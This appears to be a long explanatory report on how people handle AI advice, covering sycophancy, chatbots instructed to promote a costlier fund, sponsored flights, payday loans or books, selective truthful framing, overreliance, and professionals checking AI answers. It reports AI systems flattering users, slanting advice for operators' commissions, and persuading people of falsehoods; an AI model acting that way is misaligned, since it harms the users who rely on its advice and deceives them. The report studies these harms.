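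Two patients can also receive the same medical content in forms that are not equally useful, and checking only the medical facts would miss the difference. *Dr. Bias* (2025) compared the readability of medical advice for patients of different sexes and ethnic groups. Advice for American Indian and Alaska Native patients had the lowest readability scores in every medical category, followed closely by advice for Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. Advice for these groups was also among the longest.

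### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy probably comes partly from training models on human ratings. Okumura cites research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people tend to rate answers that match their expectations higher than more accurate ones. A model trained on such ratings learns to give the answers people hope for.

This may also explain why models leave out warnings when users want practical advice. In Okumura's experiment, only 1 of 200 answers to requests for concrete recommendations or reasons warned adequately that the evidence could not show cause and effect. When Okumura asked the models to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships", they gave the warning in 71.4% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, so they could identify the problem but had not mentioned it at first.

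An AI's agreement can do harm in personal matters, where the user often tells only one side of the story. In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI model. On average, those who used the sycophantic model rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. The differences were 2.04 and 1.45 points when participants only imagined being in a conflict.

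A sycophantic model can mislead people without telling them anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows this with a task in which people try to discover a rule about numbers. Suppose 100 sequences fit the true rule, but the user suspects a narrower rule that only 10 of them fit. The user thinks the two rules are equally likely and asks for examples. A random example of the true rule would contradict the narrower one 90% of the time, but a sycophantic model picks an example that fits both.

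A user who believes the example was chosen at random will see it as strong evidence for the wrong rule. The example had a 1 in 10 chance of coming up under the narrow rule and a 1 in 100 chance under the true one, so the odds are 10 to 1 in favour of the narrow rule. The user's confidence in it rises from 50% to 91%, and a second example raises it to 99%. Both examples are correct and the user has reasoned correctly from them, but reaches the wrong conclusion because of the examples the model left out.

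However, people may take some of this bias into account. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 participants a selection of 30 tasks, such as dividing money between investments, forecasting the stock market and deciding how much to give to another person. The participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, while others talked to an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

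The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the participant's initial view than against it. But it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82.3% had expected the opposite. The more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less, but did not drive them significantly further apart than they were without a chat.

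Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's information explains the result. People's choices converged more when the chatbot gave more facts and a larger share of opposing arguments, and its advice made answers more accurate in tasks with a correct solution. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it.

The experiment on personal conflicts does not contradict this. It compared two kinds of AI, so it cannot show whether people would have judged themselves less favourably without AI. The tasks also differed. A chatbot can give an investor information about risk, but it has only the user's account of a quarrel, so it may have less to say that could change the user's mind. The evidence for harm from ordinary sycophancy is therefore stronger for advice about relationships than for advice about money.

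### Instructions from the operator

The organisation that runs a chatbot may earn more from one product than another, and can instruct the model to recommend the more profitable one. To test how well this works, three economists at the University of Bayreuth ran an online experiment in April and May 2026 with 3,700 participants, 2,300 of whom acted as investors (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026, *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*).

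Each investor received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods. At the start, they chose how much of it, from 15 to 100 units, to put into an index fund every period. The rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. Each period, the index had a 70% chance of rising by 30% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%.

The investor then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. Fund A charged 2 units on every payment and 9% of the final value. Fund B charged 6 units on every payment and 3% of the final value. Each was cheaper on one fee, so there seemed to be a trade-off. In fact, one fund always paid more, as the formula for the final value shows:

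final value = (x − f) × (1 − m) × G

Here x is the payment in each period, f is the fee on each payment, m is the share deducted at the end, and G is the growth of the index over the six periods. G is the same for both funds, so the fund with the larger (x − f) × (1 − m) pays more however the index performs. Economists say this fund dominates the other.

For someone investing all 100 units, Fund B is better because it gives 94 × 0.97 = 91.18, while Fund A gives 98 × 0.91 = 89.18. Fund B pays 33 units more if the index rises in all six periods (G is about 16.6), and still pays 8 units more if it falls every time (G is about 4.2). For someone investing 45 units, Fund A is better because it gives 43 × 0.91 = 39.13, while Fund B gives 39 × 0.97 = 37.83. The two are equal at 66.7 units, so Fund A is the right choice up to 66 units and Fund B from 67.

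Some investors chose a fund alone, and others first talked to a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini. The chatbot had information on how much the investor was putting in and what both funds charged. The researchers told it to promote one of the funds, chosen at random, but did not suggest any arguments. In an earlier test without this instruction, the model identified the better fund in 99% of 1,000 cases, so its bad recommendations came from the instruction rather than an inability to identify the better fund.

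In a second version, investors learned that the chatbot belonged to their bank and that the bank would receive a bonus depending on which fund they chose. Another participant played the bank and received £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted fund. Other investors talked to a human adviser who could earn the same £2.50, and they also knew the adviser had a financial interest. Most of these advisers were ordinary participants, but a smaller group said they worked as financial advisers.

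| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay human adviser, interest disclosed | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional human adviser, interest disclosed | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The neutral chatbot raised that share by more than 23 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by more than 29 points when it promoted the worse one. Telling investors about the bank's interest made no significant difference in either case.

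The size of the payment also mattered. Among people who invested 67 units or more, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but fewer than half did after either chatbot had promoted the worse fund. These people were more financially literate on average, so Greubel and colleagues question whether financial literacy is enough to protect investors. However, some of these investors may have been right by luck. Many people, whatever they invested, may simply have picked the fund with the lower percentage fee, which is the better choice only for large payments. Only 28.1% of people who invested less chose correctly, and the rest picked that fund.

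The figures may not apply directly to real savings, because the stakes were tiny. By the formula, choosing the wrong fund could cost an investor at most about 13 pence, and investors also received a fixed £2.50 for taking part, so they had little reason to check the advice carefully. The disclosure also didn't tell them which fund would earn the bank its bonus, and a more specific warning might have worked better. The University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026) quotes Herweg's view that the objectives built into the system and the economic interests behind it are what ultimately matter.

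### Human advisers have conflicts of interest too

In the Bayreuth study, human advisers on commission also steered investors towards the worse fund. Lay advisers were significantly less effective at this than the bank's chatbot. Professional advisers came closer, and their results when promoting the worse fund did not differ significantly from those of the two chatbots combined, though only 200 investors had professional advisers.

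Real advisers behave in similar ways. Greubel and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, in which insurance agents in India working on commission recommended unsuitable products that were strictly worse than the alternatives. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero found that some advisers invest their own money in the same expensive products they recommend, so the conflict need not involve dishonesty.

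The stronger influence of AI is also an advantage when the advice is good. Suppose an adviser promotes the better fund in a share p of cases. On the Bayreuth figures, the bank's chatbot leads to more correct choices than no advice if

90.0p + 35.2(1 − p) > 63.7

This is true when p is above 52%, or about 48% for a lay adviser. The chatbot would do more good if either always promoted the better fund, and more harm if either always promoted the worse one. Whether a bank's customers are better off with a person therefore depends less on who gives the advice than on how often their interests match the bank's.

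### Sponsored products

In Bayreuth, the operator told the model which fund to promote. Much weaker hints can also slant advice. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as travel assistants for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged the models to favour these airlines but did not require it. The user could take a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much.

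Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half of the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of cases, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. The user's apparent wealth also affected the advice. On average, the models recommended the more expensive sponsored flight to 64.1% of well-off users and 48.6% of disadvantaged ones, although the cheaper flight was the better deal for both groups.

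Users can sometimes remove this kind of bias themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% with the open-weight models and from 53.0% to zero with the OpenAI models. A table puts the two prices side by side, which leaves little room for selective emphasis.

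But a table can compare only the options in it. In another test, a user described financial distress, and the operator's sponsors were payday lenders, which offer expensive short-term loans. Both OpenAI models promoted them in all 200 trials. A table comparing three payday lenders might help this user find the cheapest loan, but it wouldn't help them see that none of the loans was a good idea.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether people follow sponsored recommendations by asking 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book. A random fifth of the books were sponsored. With a normal search page that listed sponsored books first, 22.4% of participants chose a sponsored book. With a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally, 26.8% did, which was not significantly more. When the researchers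 told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books, the share rose to 61.2%, so the increase came from the persuasion rather than the chat format.

This experiment also tested a more specific disclosure than the one in Bayreuth. One group read a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, and saw the word "Sponsored" next to each promoted book. In that group, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, not significantly fewer than without the labels. The disclosure in Bayreuth therefore probably did not fail only because it was vague. The labels may have had an effect too small for the experiment to detect, but they clearly did not bring people's choices back to normal.

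The harm is less clear than with the funds. Sponsored books were no worse on average than the others, and participants in all groups were about equally willing to keep their book instead of taking a dollar. About 5% of those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot changed their minds and took the money after learning about the promotion.

These experiments show what models can do when operators ask them to, but they don't show what the main chatbots do now. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertising in ChatGPT and said the ads would be clearly labelled and separate from the answers (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *OpenAI's New Business Model*, 2026). In August, it extended advertising to 31 European markets (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, 2026). If the ads stay separate, they are more like the sponsored places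 on the search page than the persuasive chatbot.

Still, some chatbots already phrase product advice as a persuasive seller might. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, three times each. ChatGPT expressed a personal preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of the answers in which it recommended products, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. The researchers did not test whether advertising influenced these choices.

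### How true statements can mislead

Advice can be biased without containing an error that a reviewer could check, such as a wrong date or a rule that does not exist. Suppose a chatbot tells someone investing 100 units in the Bayreuth experiment that Fund A charges only 2 units per payment, a third of what Fund B charges. The statement is true and relevant, but Fund A is the worse choice. To notice the problem, a reviewer would have to ask what is missing and then work out the total cost of both funds.

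The chatbots that sold books relied mostly on this kind of selection. Salvi and colleagues found outright false claims in only about 3% more of the descriptions of sponsored books than of the others. Instead, the models wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book, and they added warnings to their descriptions of the other books or kept those descriptions flat and cursory. Participants were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot played down the alternatives. Glowing praise did not predict their choices, perhaps because almost every sponsored book received it. Fewer than a quarter of participants noticed any bias.

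Other biases, like the screening tool's excess of dengue diagnoses, show up only across many answers. In the salary experiment, the gap between men and women ranged from 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations, depending on the model. By the usual sample-size formula, an auditor would need about 50 answers for each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting the largest gap, and about 800 for the smallest.

Auditors also have to collect answers from the website that consumers use. Researchers often send their questions through an API, a connection meant for software developers, because it is easier to automate than the public website. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked ChatGPT the same shopping questions both ways, a fraction of a second apart, the two sets of answers shared on average only 12% of their source websites. An audit through the API could therefore miss a bias that consumers encounter,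 or find one that they never see.

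## Can people spot bad AI advice, alone or by talking it over?

Most people read a chatbot's advice on their own, so they get the first chance to notice a mistake. Experiments from 2026 suggest that they often miss it, even when they have time to check. A second person can help, but how much depends heavily on what that person knows and where they learned it.

### Answering with an AI at hand

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could leave any question blank or write "I don't know". Some participants could also consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, and the model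 got them wrong almost every time.

In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those with AI declined 6%. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with AI got 9.2%. In one experiment, confidence averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. Participants with AI gave more answers but fewer correct ones, so some of them must have got a question wrong that they could have got right alone.

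Three of the experiments tested whether money would make people more careful. Half the participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table shows results from the first experiment to remind people of these payments at every question.

| Condition | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% |
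| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% |

The payments helped a little. With them, people consulted the AI for 4.53 of the six questions on average, compared with 5.27 without payments, and got more answers right. But at these rates, someone with AI would still lose about 36 cents over the six questions and someone without it about 3 cents, while declining every question would have cost nothing. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as summaries do in search results. People declined 1% of the questions without payments and 7% with them.

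Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the participants cannot have been delegating sensibly, because the AI was nearly always wrong. But the participants didn't know that. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly, so someone used to such models had some reason to trust the answers. The experiments show what happens when an AI fails where people expect it to succeed, but not how often this happens or whether people would also stop admitting when they don't know something if the AI were usually right.

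### Looking up the answer

An obvious way to catch bad advice is to check it against other sources. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 106 freelancers in the UK, who answered 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right, then read GPT-4's answer and estimated again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and gave a final estimate. GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly, and the participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

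After their research, the participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped somewhat. But they answered 73% to 74% of the questions correctly, about what they would have scored by accepting every answer from GPT-4.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the result to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. One participant who became more confident in a wrong answer explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Failing to find a contradiction is weak evidence that an answer is right when readers don't know the field, because they may not recognise the relevant rule even when it is on the page.

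Half of the participants also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answer. The list did not improve their accuracy. Experts judged only 39% of the questions that accompanied wrong answers likely to lead a non-specialist towards the truth.

This version of GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the questions were hard. A person can check in a minute whether a firm is on the financial regulator's register, but checking works much less well when the user has to interpret what they find.

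### Why general warnings do little

People reject some AI advice, but they are not very good at choosing which. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of AI advice based on more than one kind of data, the AI was right in 75% of trials. Participants rejected about 39% of its wrong advice and 28% of its right advice. Because right advice was three times as common, they introduced errors more than twice as often as they corrected them. If each decision had two options, they were right about 64% of the time, less often than if they had always followed the AI.

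A warning that AI can be wrong gives people a reason to reject more advice, without telling them which advice to reject. Suppose an AI is right in a share a of cases, and each question has two possible answers. A warning raises the rejection of wrong advice by w percentage points and the rejection of right advice by r points. It improves accuracy only if

(1 − a) × w > a × r

With an AI that is right 75% of the time, w has to be more than three times r. At 90%, it has to be more than nine times r. As models improve, general scepticism therefore becomes less useful, and people need to be more selective about what they doubt. (The formula counts all mistakes equally. When wrong advice could kill someone and rejecting right advice costs only a phone call, more scepticism can be worthwhile even if it lowers accuracy.)

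An interface's design can also change how much advice people accept without making them any better at judging it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people accepted 67.8% of correct advice with one version of the interface and 77.4% with another, but the share of wrong advice they rejected fell from 43.8% to 35.4%.

The evidence on short lessons is limited and not encouraging. A preprint by Puppart and Aru, listed as further reading in *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, found that a short lesson in AI literacy did not reduce overreliance. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, cite studies in which carefully designed training reduced inappropriate reliance, but note that it has worked only for people with certain characteristics. Training about a specific weakness, such as chatbots mixing up different states' rules on benefits, may do better because people can learn which answers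 to doubt. But specific information does not always help, since the disclosures of commercial interests described earlier were more specific than a general warning and also failed.

### Learning from an AI's mistakes

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn from experience which chatbots to trust, using questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. In the largest of their four experiments, 420 psychology students first answered 30 questions alone and then received AI advice on five of them. The researchers told the AI which answer to argue for, so that it was right on the first four questions for some students and wrong on all four for the others.

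On the fifth question, the AI always argued for a wrong answer. For each student, this was the question they had earlier answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. Half of the students saw the correct answer after each question, and half never did. The table shows how many of those who discussed the fifth question with the AI then switched to its wrong answer.

| Did students see the correct answers? | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
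|---|---|---|
| Yes | 67% | 21% |
| No | 38% | 48% |

Students who saw the correct answers learned to distrust the bad adviser. Those who did not see them were not more careful to a statistically significant degree with an AI that had been wrong four times in a row (38% versus 48%). Even with feedback, two thirds of the students who had watched the AI get four answers right then gave up a correct answer of their own because of its advice.

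People rarely get quick feedback on the advice they follow in real life. A claimant who fails to report a gift may learn of the mistake months later, when the agency asks for its money back, and someone who follows bad advice about a quarrel may never learn it was bad. An adviser who knows the answers to some of a client's questions could provide some of this feedback, though Jones and colleagues did not test this.

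The conversation itself made the AI more persuasive. In the experiment, 42% of the students who had a conversation with the AI switched to the wrong answer, compared with 17% of those who received only a one-line hint with the AI's answer.

### Getting a second opinion

Lu and colleagues tested the simplest form of human help, another person's opinion next to the AI's. They asked 428 online workers to decide whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. An AI model recommended an answer for each review and was correct on 15 of them. Some participants saw only this recommendation, while the rest also saw the verdict of another worker, who had read the review without AI.

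The second opinion reduced overreliance by 0.26 to 0.44 standard deviations, depending on how often the other worker disagreed with the AI. It also increased underreliance by a smaller amount, and accuracy did not change significantly. The AI was right on 15 reviews and wrong on five, so the increase in underreliance affected three times as many reviews as the reduction in overreliance. For example, if a second opinion led people to reject an additional 12% of the five wrong recommendations and an additional 4% of the 15 right ones, they would gain and lose the same amount, 0.6 of a correct answer.

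In another experiment, with 516 participants, Lu and colleagues attributed some of the second opinions to another AI model. The results were similar, so people responded to the content of the opinions, whether they were attributed to a person or an AI.

A final experiment, with 336 participants, let people decide when to ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once relied less on wrong advice without rejecting more correct advice, but only when the second opinions agreed with the AI fairly often. This is the most promising of the three results but also the least certain, because people who ask may differ from those who don't. Asking could plausibly work better because someone who asks only when something looks odd will hear fewer mistaken objections to good advice.

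The other workers in these experiments had no special knowledge and gave verdicts without reasons. A friend who can explain an objection might be more useful, because the user can then judge whether the objection is sound.

### Discussing it in a group

Groups have not consistently done better than individuals at spotting bad AI advice, even though discussion lets people give reasons. In *Comparing the Behavior and Performance of Groups and Individuals*, Chiang and Li studied people who used AI to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and found that groups relied on wrong AI advice more than individuals did. Some group members may treat the AI's recommendation as the starting point, while others may go along with the majority to avoid an argument.

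A 2023 study by Uchendu and colleagues, cited in Fu and Hanaki's *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (2024), had a more favourable result. Both experts and non-experts recognised AI-written text better after a group discussion than on their own. The results may differ because these participants were judging the text itself, so each could notice something the others had missed. Group members who have all seen the same recommendation have fewer independent observations to share.

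The quiz teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* were seldom misled by AI, but when a team had a wrong answer and one AI agreed with it, the team failed to adopt correct advice from another AI 64.5% of the time. The teams that were best at answering questions were not the best at using AI. One strong team rejected too much good advice, and one weak team accepted too much bad advice. A knowledgeable friend may therefore be a poor judge of when to listen to a chatbot.

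In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants consulted panels of several AIs on three kinds of decision. When the AIs all agreed, participants were under strong pressure to conform and relied on the advice too much. The pressure was weaker when a minority of the panel disagreed. If human dissent has the same effect, a friend who disagrees with a chatbot could help simply by making the user think again.

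### What a conversation partner can add

A partner helps most by bringing knowledge from a different source. Suppose a chatbot is wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions, and a friend who has not seen its answers is also wrong on 20%, but their errors are unrelated. Both will be wrong 4% of the time and both right 64%, so when they agree, the chance that they are wrong is 4 ÷ 68, or about 6%. If the friend got the answer from the same chatbot, the two will always agree, and the chance that they are wrong is still 20%. The user cannot tell these two kinds of agreement apart just by looking at the answers, so it is worth asking the friend where they got theirs.

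Second opinions vary in how independent they are. A friend who has never used the chatbot may have read the same mistaken forum post it was trained on. Two chatbots may also share much of their training text, which would make the second a weaker check than it seems.

A partner can also ask questions and supply missing facts. In the Oxford study described earlier, the chatbot gave dangerous advice about a headache because nobody had mentioned that it came on suddenly. A relative who was in the room at the time might supply that fact without any medical knowledge. A relative could also tell the claimant in Los Angeles that her brother paid the landlord directly, which changes whether the money counts as income.

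A partner is also more useful if they don't try to please the user. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the strategy most closely associated with persuading people, so a chatbot that flatters has an advantage over a friend who doesn't. Friends can be sycophantic too, particularly when they have heard only one side of a quarrel.

A friend who is right may still fail to persuade someone. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, some participants received advice from GPT-5 and others from another participant, without being told which. The researchers assigned each adviser an answer to defend, whether or not the adviser believed it. GPT-5 persuaded people in 83% of its conversations, and the human advisers did so in 65% of theirs. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long, and it could probably draw on more information about the subjects.

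The human advisers were less persuasive than GPT-5, especially when they were wrong. In the final conversations, where the adviser always disagreed with the participant, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time with a true answer and 33% with a false one, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. This suggests that people can resist a mistaken person more easily than a mistaken AI, although the drop from true to false answers was not significantly larger for humans than for GPT-5. Human advisers succeeded only 26% of the time when they defended a false answer they had earlier rejected, but 43% when they had believed it from the start. Someone who believes an error may therefore mislead more than someone who defends it without believing it.

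Deference to AI could also limit a friend's influence. Fu and Hanaki asked students to estimate how much of a news article AI had written. The students gave more weight to advice from GPT-4 than to advice from fellow students. This was reasonable, because GPT-4's estimates were better. People may also defer to AI more on this subject than on others. In an additional experiment with advice from language experts, students relied on the experts more than on GPT-4, but less than students in the main experiment had relied on GPT-4.

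There is little direct evidence on whether talking to another person helps people spot bad AI advice. No participant in these experiments discussed a chatbot's advice about their own health, money or family with a friend, relative or adviser. The second opinions in Lu and colleagues' study came without any conversation, and the human advisers in Jones and colleagues' study replaced the AI instead of commenting on its advice. The case for talking to someone rests mostly on reasoning about what that person knows. It is strongest when they know the subject or the user's circumstances and have not consulted the same chatbot.

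### An AI as the corrective partner

People could also discuss a doubtful claim with an AI assigned to correct it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known evidence, a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues. Participants explained why they believed a conspiracy theory, and a chatbot respectfully countered their reasons. Their belief fell by 22%, and the reduction lasted. In a follow-up, the effect disappeared when the chatbot tried to persuade people without evidence against the theory.

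An AI can use the same skill to spread falsehoods. Jones and colleagues' first experiment ended with a conversation about a question the student had been unsure of. The AI persuaded students 76% of the time when it argued for the truth and 82% of the time when it argued for a falsehood, which is not a significant difference. It was allowed to invent false information, which an ordinary chatbot is not. Jones and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, in which language models were better than human participants at convincing people of both true and false statements.

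True answers did have an advantage when people already knew something about the subject. Across two experiments combined, on the first question the students discussed, where they had been confident of their answers, the AI succeeded 84% of the time with a true answer and 57% with a false one. People mostly ask for advice about things they don't know, so they will often lack this protection.

A corrective AI also makes mistakes. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) found that AI fact-checks can make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. Before their experiment, Rani and colleagues tested their GPT-4o-based chatbot on 55 news items and removed the six (11%) that it misjudged. Their participants therefore discussed only items that the chatbot had judged correctly in that test. Outside the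 laboratory, nobody can remove the errors in advance, and a persuasive chatbot would also argue for its mistakes.

Rani and colleagues tested whether such conversations teach people to recognise false news themselves. For a month, 67 participants judged pictures with headlines, discussed them with the chatbot and then judged new ones alone. With the chatbot's help, their accuracy improved by 21% on average. But when they judged new items alone, their accuracy was 15.3% lower in week 4 than at the start. According to MIT News, about a quarter of the participants felt they were getting better even as their performance declined.

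The participants may not have lost a skill. They also judged some items alone before each conversation, and their accuracy on these did not change significantly over the month. They may have been tired after talking to the chatbot, or less inclined to think hard once it had done the work for them. Each test also had only about four new items per person. It is clearer that a month of corrections did not teach people to manage without the chatbot.

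Another approach, called inoculation or prebunking, prepares people before they meet a falsehood. It warns them about a misleading technique, or shows them a weak example of it, so they recognise it later. Rani and colleagues, reviewing the research, describe it as promising but note that someone has to anticipate the technique and that the protection often doesn't extend to other kinds of misinformation. Lessons on common fallacies have also improved people's detection of fake news. Neither method would obviously help with a wrong benefits rule or a missing deadline, because such errors involve no trick to learn to recognise.

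### Why a corrected claim can keep its influence

A false claim in AI advice may still affect what a user does after a friend or adviser spots the mistake and tells them. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. Rani and colleagues cite reviews confirming that even detailed corrections rarely remove all traces of the original claim.

One reason is that the claim explained something. Suppose a chatbot tells the woman in Los Angeles that she need not report her brother's $200 because it is a one-off payment, like a tax refund. If a caseworker replies only that this is wrong, the woman has no other explanation, and she may remember "one-off payments don't count" the next time someone gives her money. Corrections work better when they replace the false explanation with a true one. The caseworker could tell her that tax refunds are exempt, but that California exempts one-off gifts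 only up to $30 in three months.

Repetition also makes a claim feel true, because familiar statements are easier to process and people mistake that ease for accuracy. Knowing the facts does not reliably prevent this. Someone who gets the same wrong answer from a chatbot several times will find it more familiar than a correction they heard once. Reminders of the false claim can backfire when people are distracted or under mental strain, as someone with a benefits problem or a worrying symptom may well be. So it is probably better for the caseworker to start with the right rule, mention the chatbot's mistake once, and give the client the rule in writing.

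## Do professionals who pass on AI advice catch its errors?

In experiments, caseworkers, bankers and doctors catch some errors in AI advice, but they also accept wrong advice on questions they would have answered correctly alone. Their clients can still be better off overall, because the AI's right answers correct many of the professionals' own mistakes. Professionals should also be better than most friends or relatives at checking AI advice, because they know their subject and can ask about a client's circumstances.

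### Caseworkers with good and bad chatbots

Between May and July 2025, Gosciak and colleagues gave 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles a test of 45 multiple-choice questions about California's food-assistance rules. The caseworkers had four years of experience on average, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up. A control group of 31 answered without suggestions. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had prepared these suggestions in advance to control how many were wrong. The worst version of the chatbot was right on 24 of the 45 questions (53%), and the best was right on all of them.

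Caseworkers without a chatbot got 49% of the questions right, about twice what they would have got by guessing. The questions were deliberately hard, based on mistakes that auditors find in the work of government eligibility staff, who have more training on food assistance than these caseworkers. Average scores rose to 57% with chatbots that were 53% to 73% accurate, 73% with chatbots that were 80% to 93% accurate, and 76% with chatbots that were at least 96% accurate. The chatbots barely changed how long the caseworkers took.

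These averages don't show the harm from wrong suggestions. For 35 questions, some caseworkers saw a right suggestion and others saw a wrong one. The table shows how many answered correctly with each kind of suggestion.

| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4 questions) | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium (11 questions) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
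| Hard (20 questions) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |
| All 35 questions | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% |

Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer without help. Right suggestions helped most on hard ones. A chatbot therefore has to be much more accurate to be useful on easy questions. If it is right in a share a of cases, it raises the average score only if

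a × gain from a right suggestion > (1 − a) × loss from a wrong suggestion

On hard questions, a correct suggestion raises accuracy by 45.3 percentage points and a wrong one lowers it by 9.2, so a chatbot that is right more than 17% of the time would help. On easy questions, a correct suggestion adds only 10.4 points and a wrong one takes away 45.3, so the chatbot would have to be right more than 81% of the time. Nava's chatbot for caseworkers answered 85% of the study's questions correctly in multiple-choice form, but only 76% of a subset when it had to write out its answers. If it is no more accurate on easy questions than on the rest, it may be close to doing more harm than good on them.

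The 81% figure is rough because it is based on only four questions. The experiment may also exaggerate the harm, because the researchers chose the most plausible wrong suggestion for each question, and a caseworker at their desk could look up the rule.

The caseworkers could not tell whether their chatbot was good or bad. The correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They reported following about 70% of its suggestions, and how often they agreed with it did not change significantly with its quality. More experienced caseworkers scored only slightly better.

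### Why better chatbots stopped helping

Caseworkers' scores kept pace with the chatbot's accuracy up to about 80%, then fell behind, with a large gap above 90%. Gosciak and colleagues call this the AI underreliance plateau: people consistently do worse than the AI help available to them. Even when the chatbot was always right, and copying it would have scored 100%, caseworkers answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly.

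The plateau occurs because the caseworkers could not tell good suggestions from bad. On the 35 questions in the table, replacing a wrong suggestion with a right one raised the chance of a correct answer by 54 percentage points, from 18.5% to 72.9%. For someone who always copied the chatbot, it would have raised the chance by 100 points. As the chatbot improves, it also makes fewer errors for caseworkers to catch, so a larger share of their disagreements with it are mistakes.

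Gosciak and colleagues think failing to use good advice is a much larger problem than accepting bad advice, at least if chatbots keep improving. The figures in the table support this view if all mistakes count equally. If a chatbot were right on 85 of 100 such questions, caseworkers would still answer about 23 of those 85 wrongly, along with about 12 of the other 15. They would have got many of those 12 wrong without the chatbot too.

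Some mistakes harm the client more than others. A client who is wrongly told that a gift does not count as income may later have to repay benefits, while one who reports a gift unnecessarily may lose only a little time. Urging caseworkers to trust the chatbot more would also make them accept more of its errors, unless they learned which suggestions to trust.

### Bankers with the final say

In a German experiment, bankers neither improved AI advice nor made it significantly worse. For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering whether to let customers invest in personal loans. The AI was a predictive model rather than a chatbot. It was trained on about a million past loans to predict whether a borrower would default, and it was right 73% of the time.

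In September 2021, 27 bankers each assessed ten loans, first alone and then with the AI's estimate of the risk. They received €10 for a correct recommendation, but only two of their recommendations, chosen at random, counted for payment. They did not see whether the AI recommended investing, because the researchers wanted them to think about the risk for themselves.
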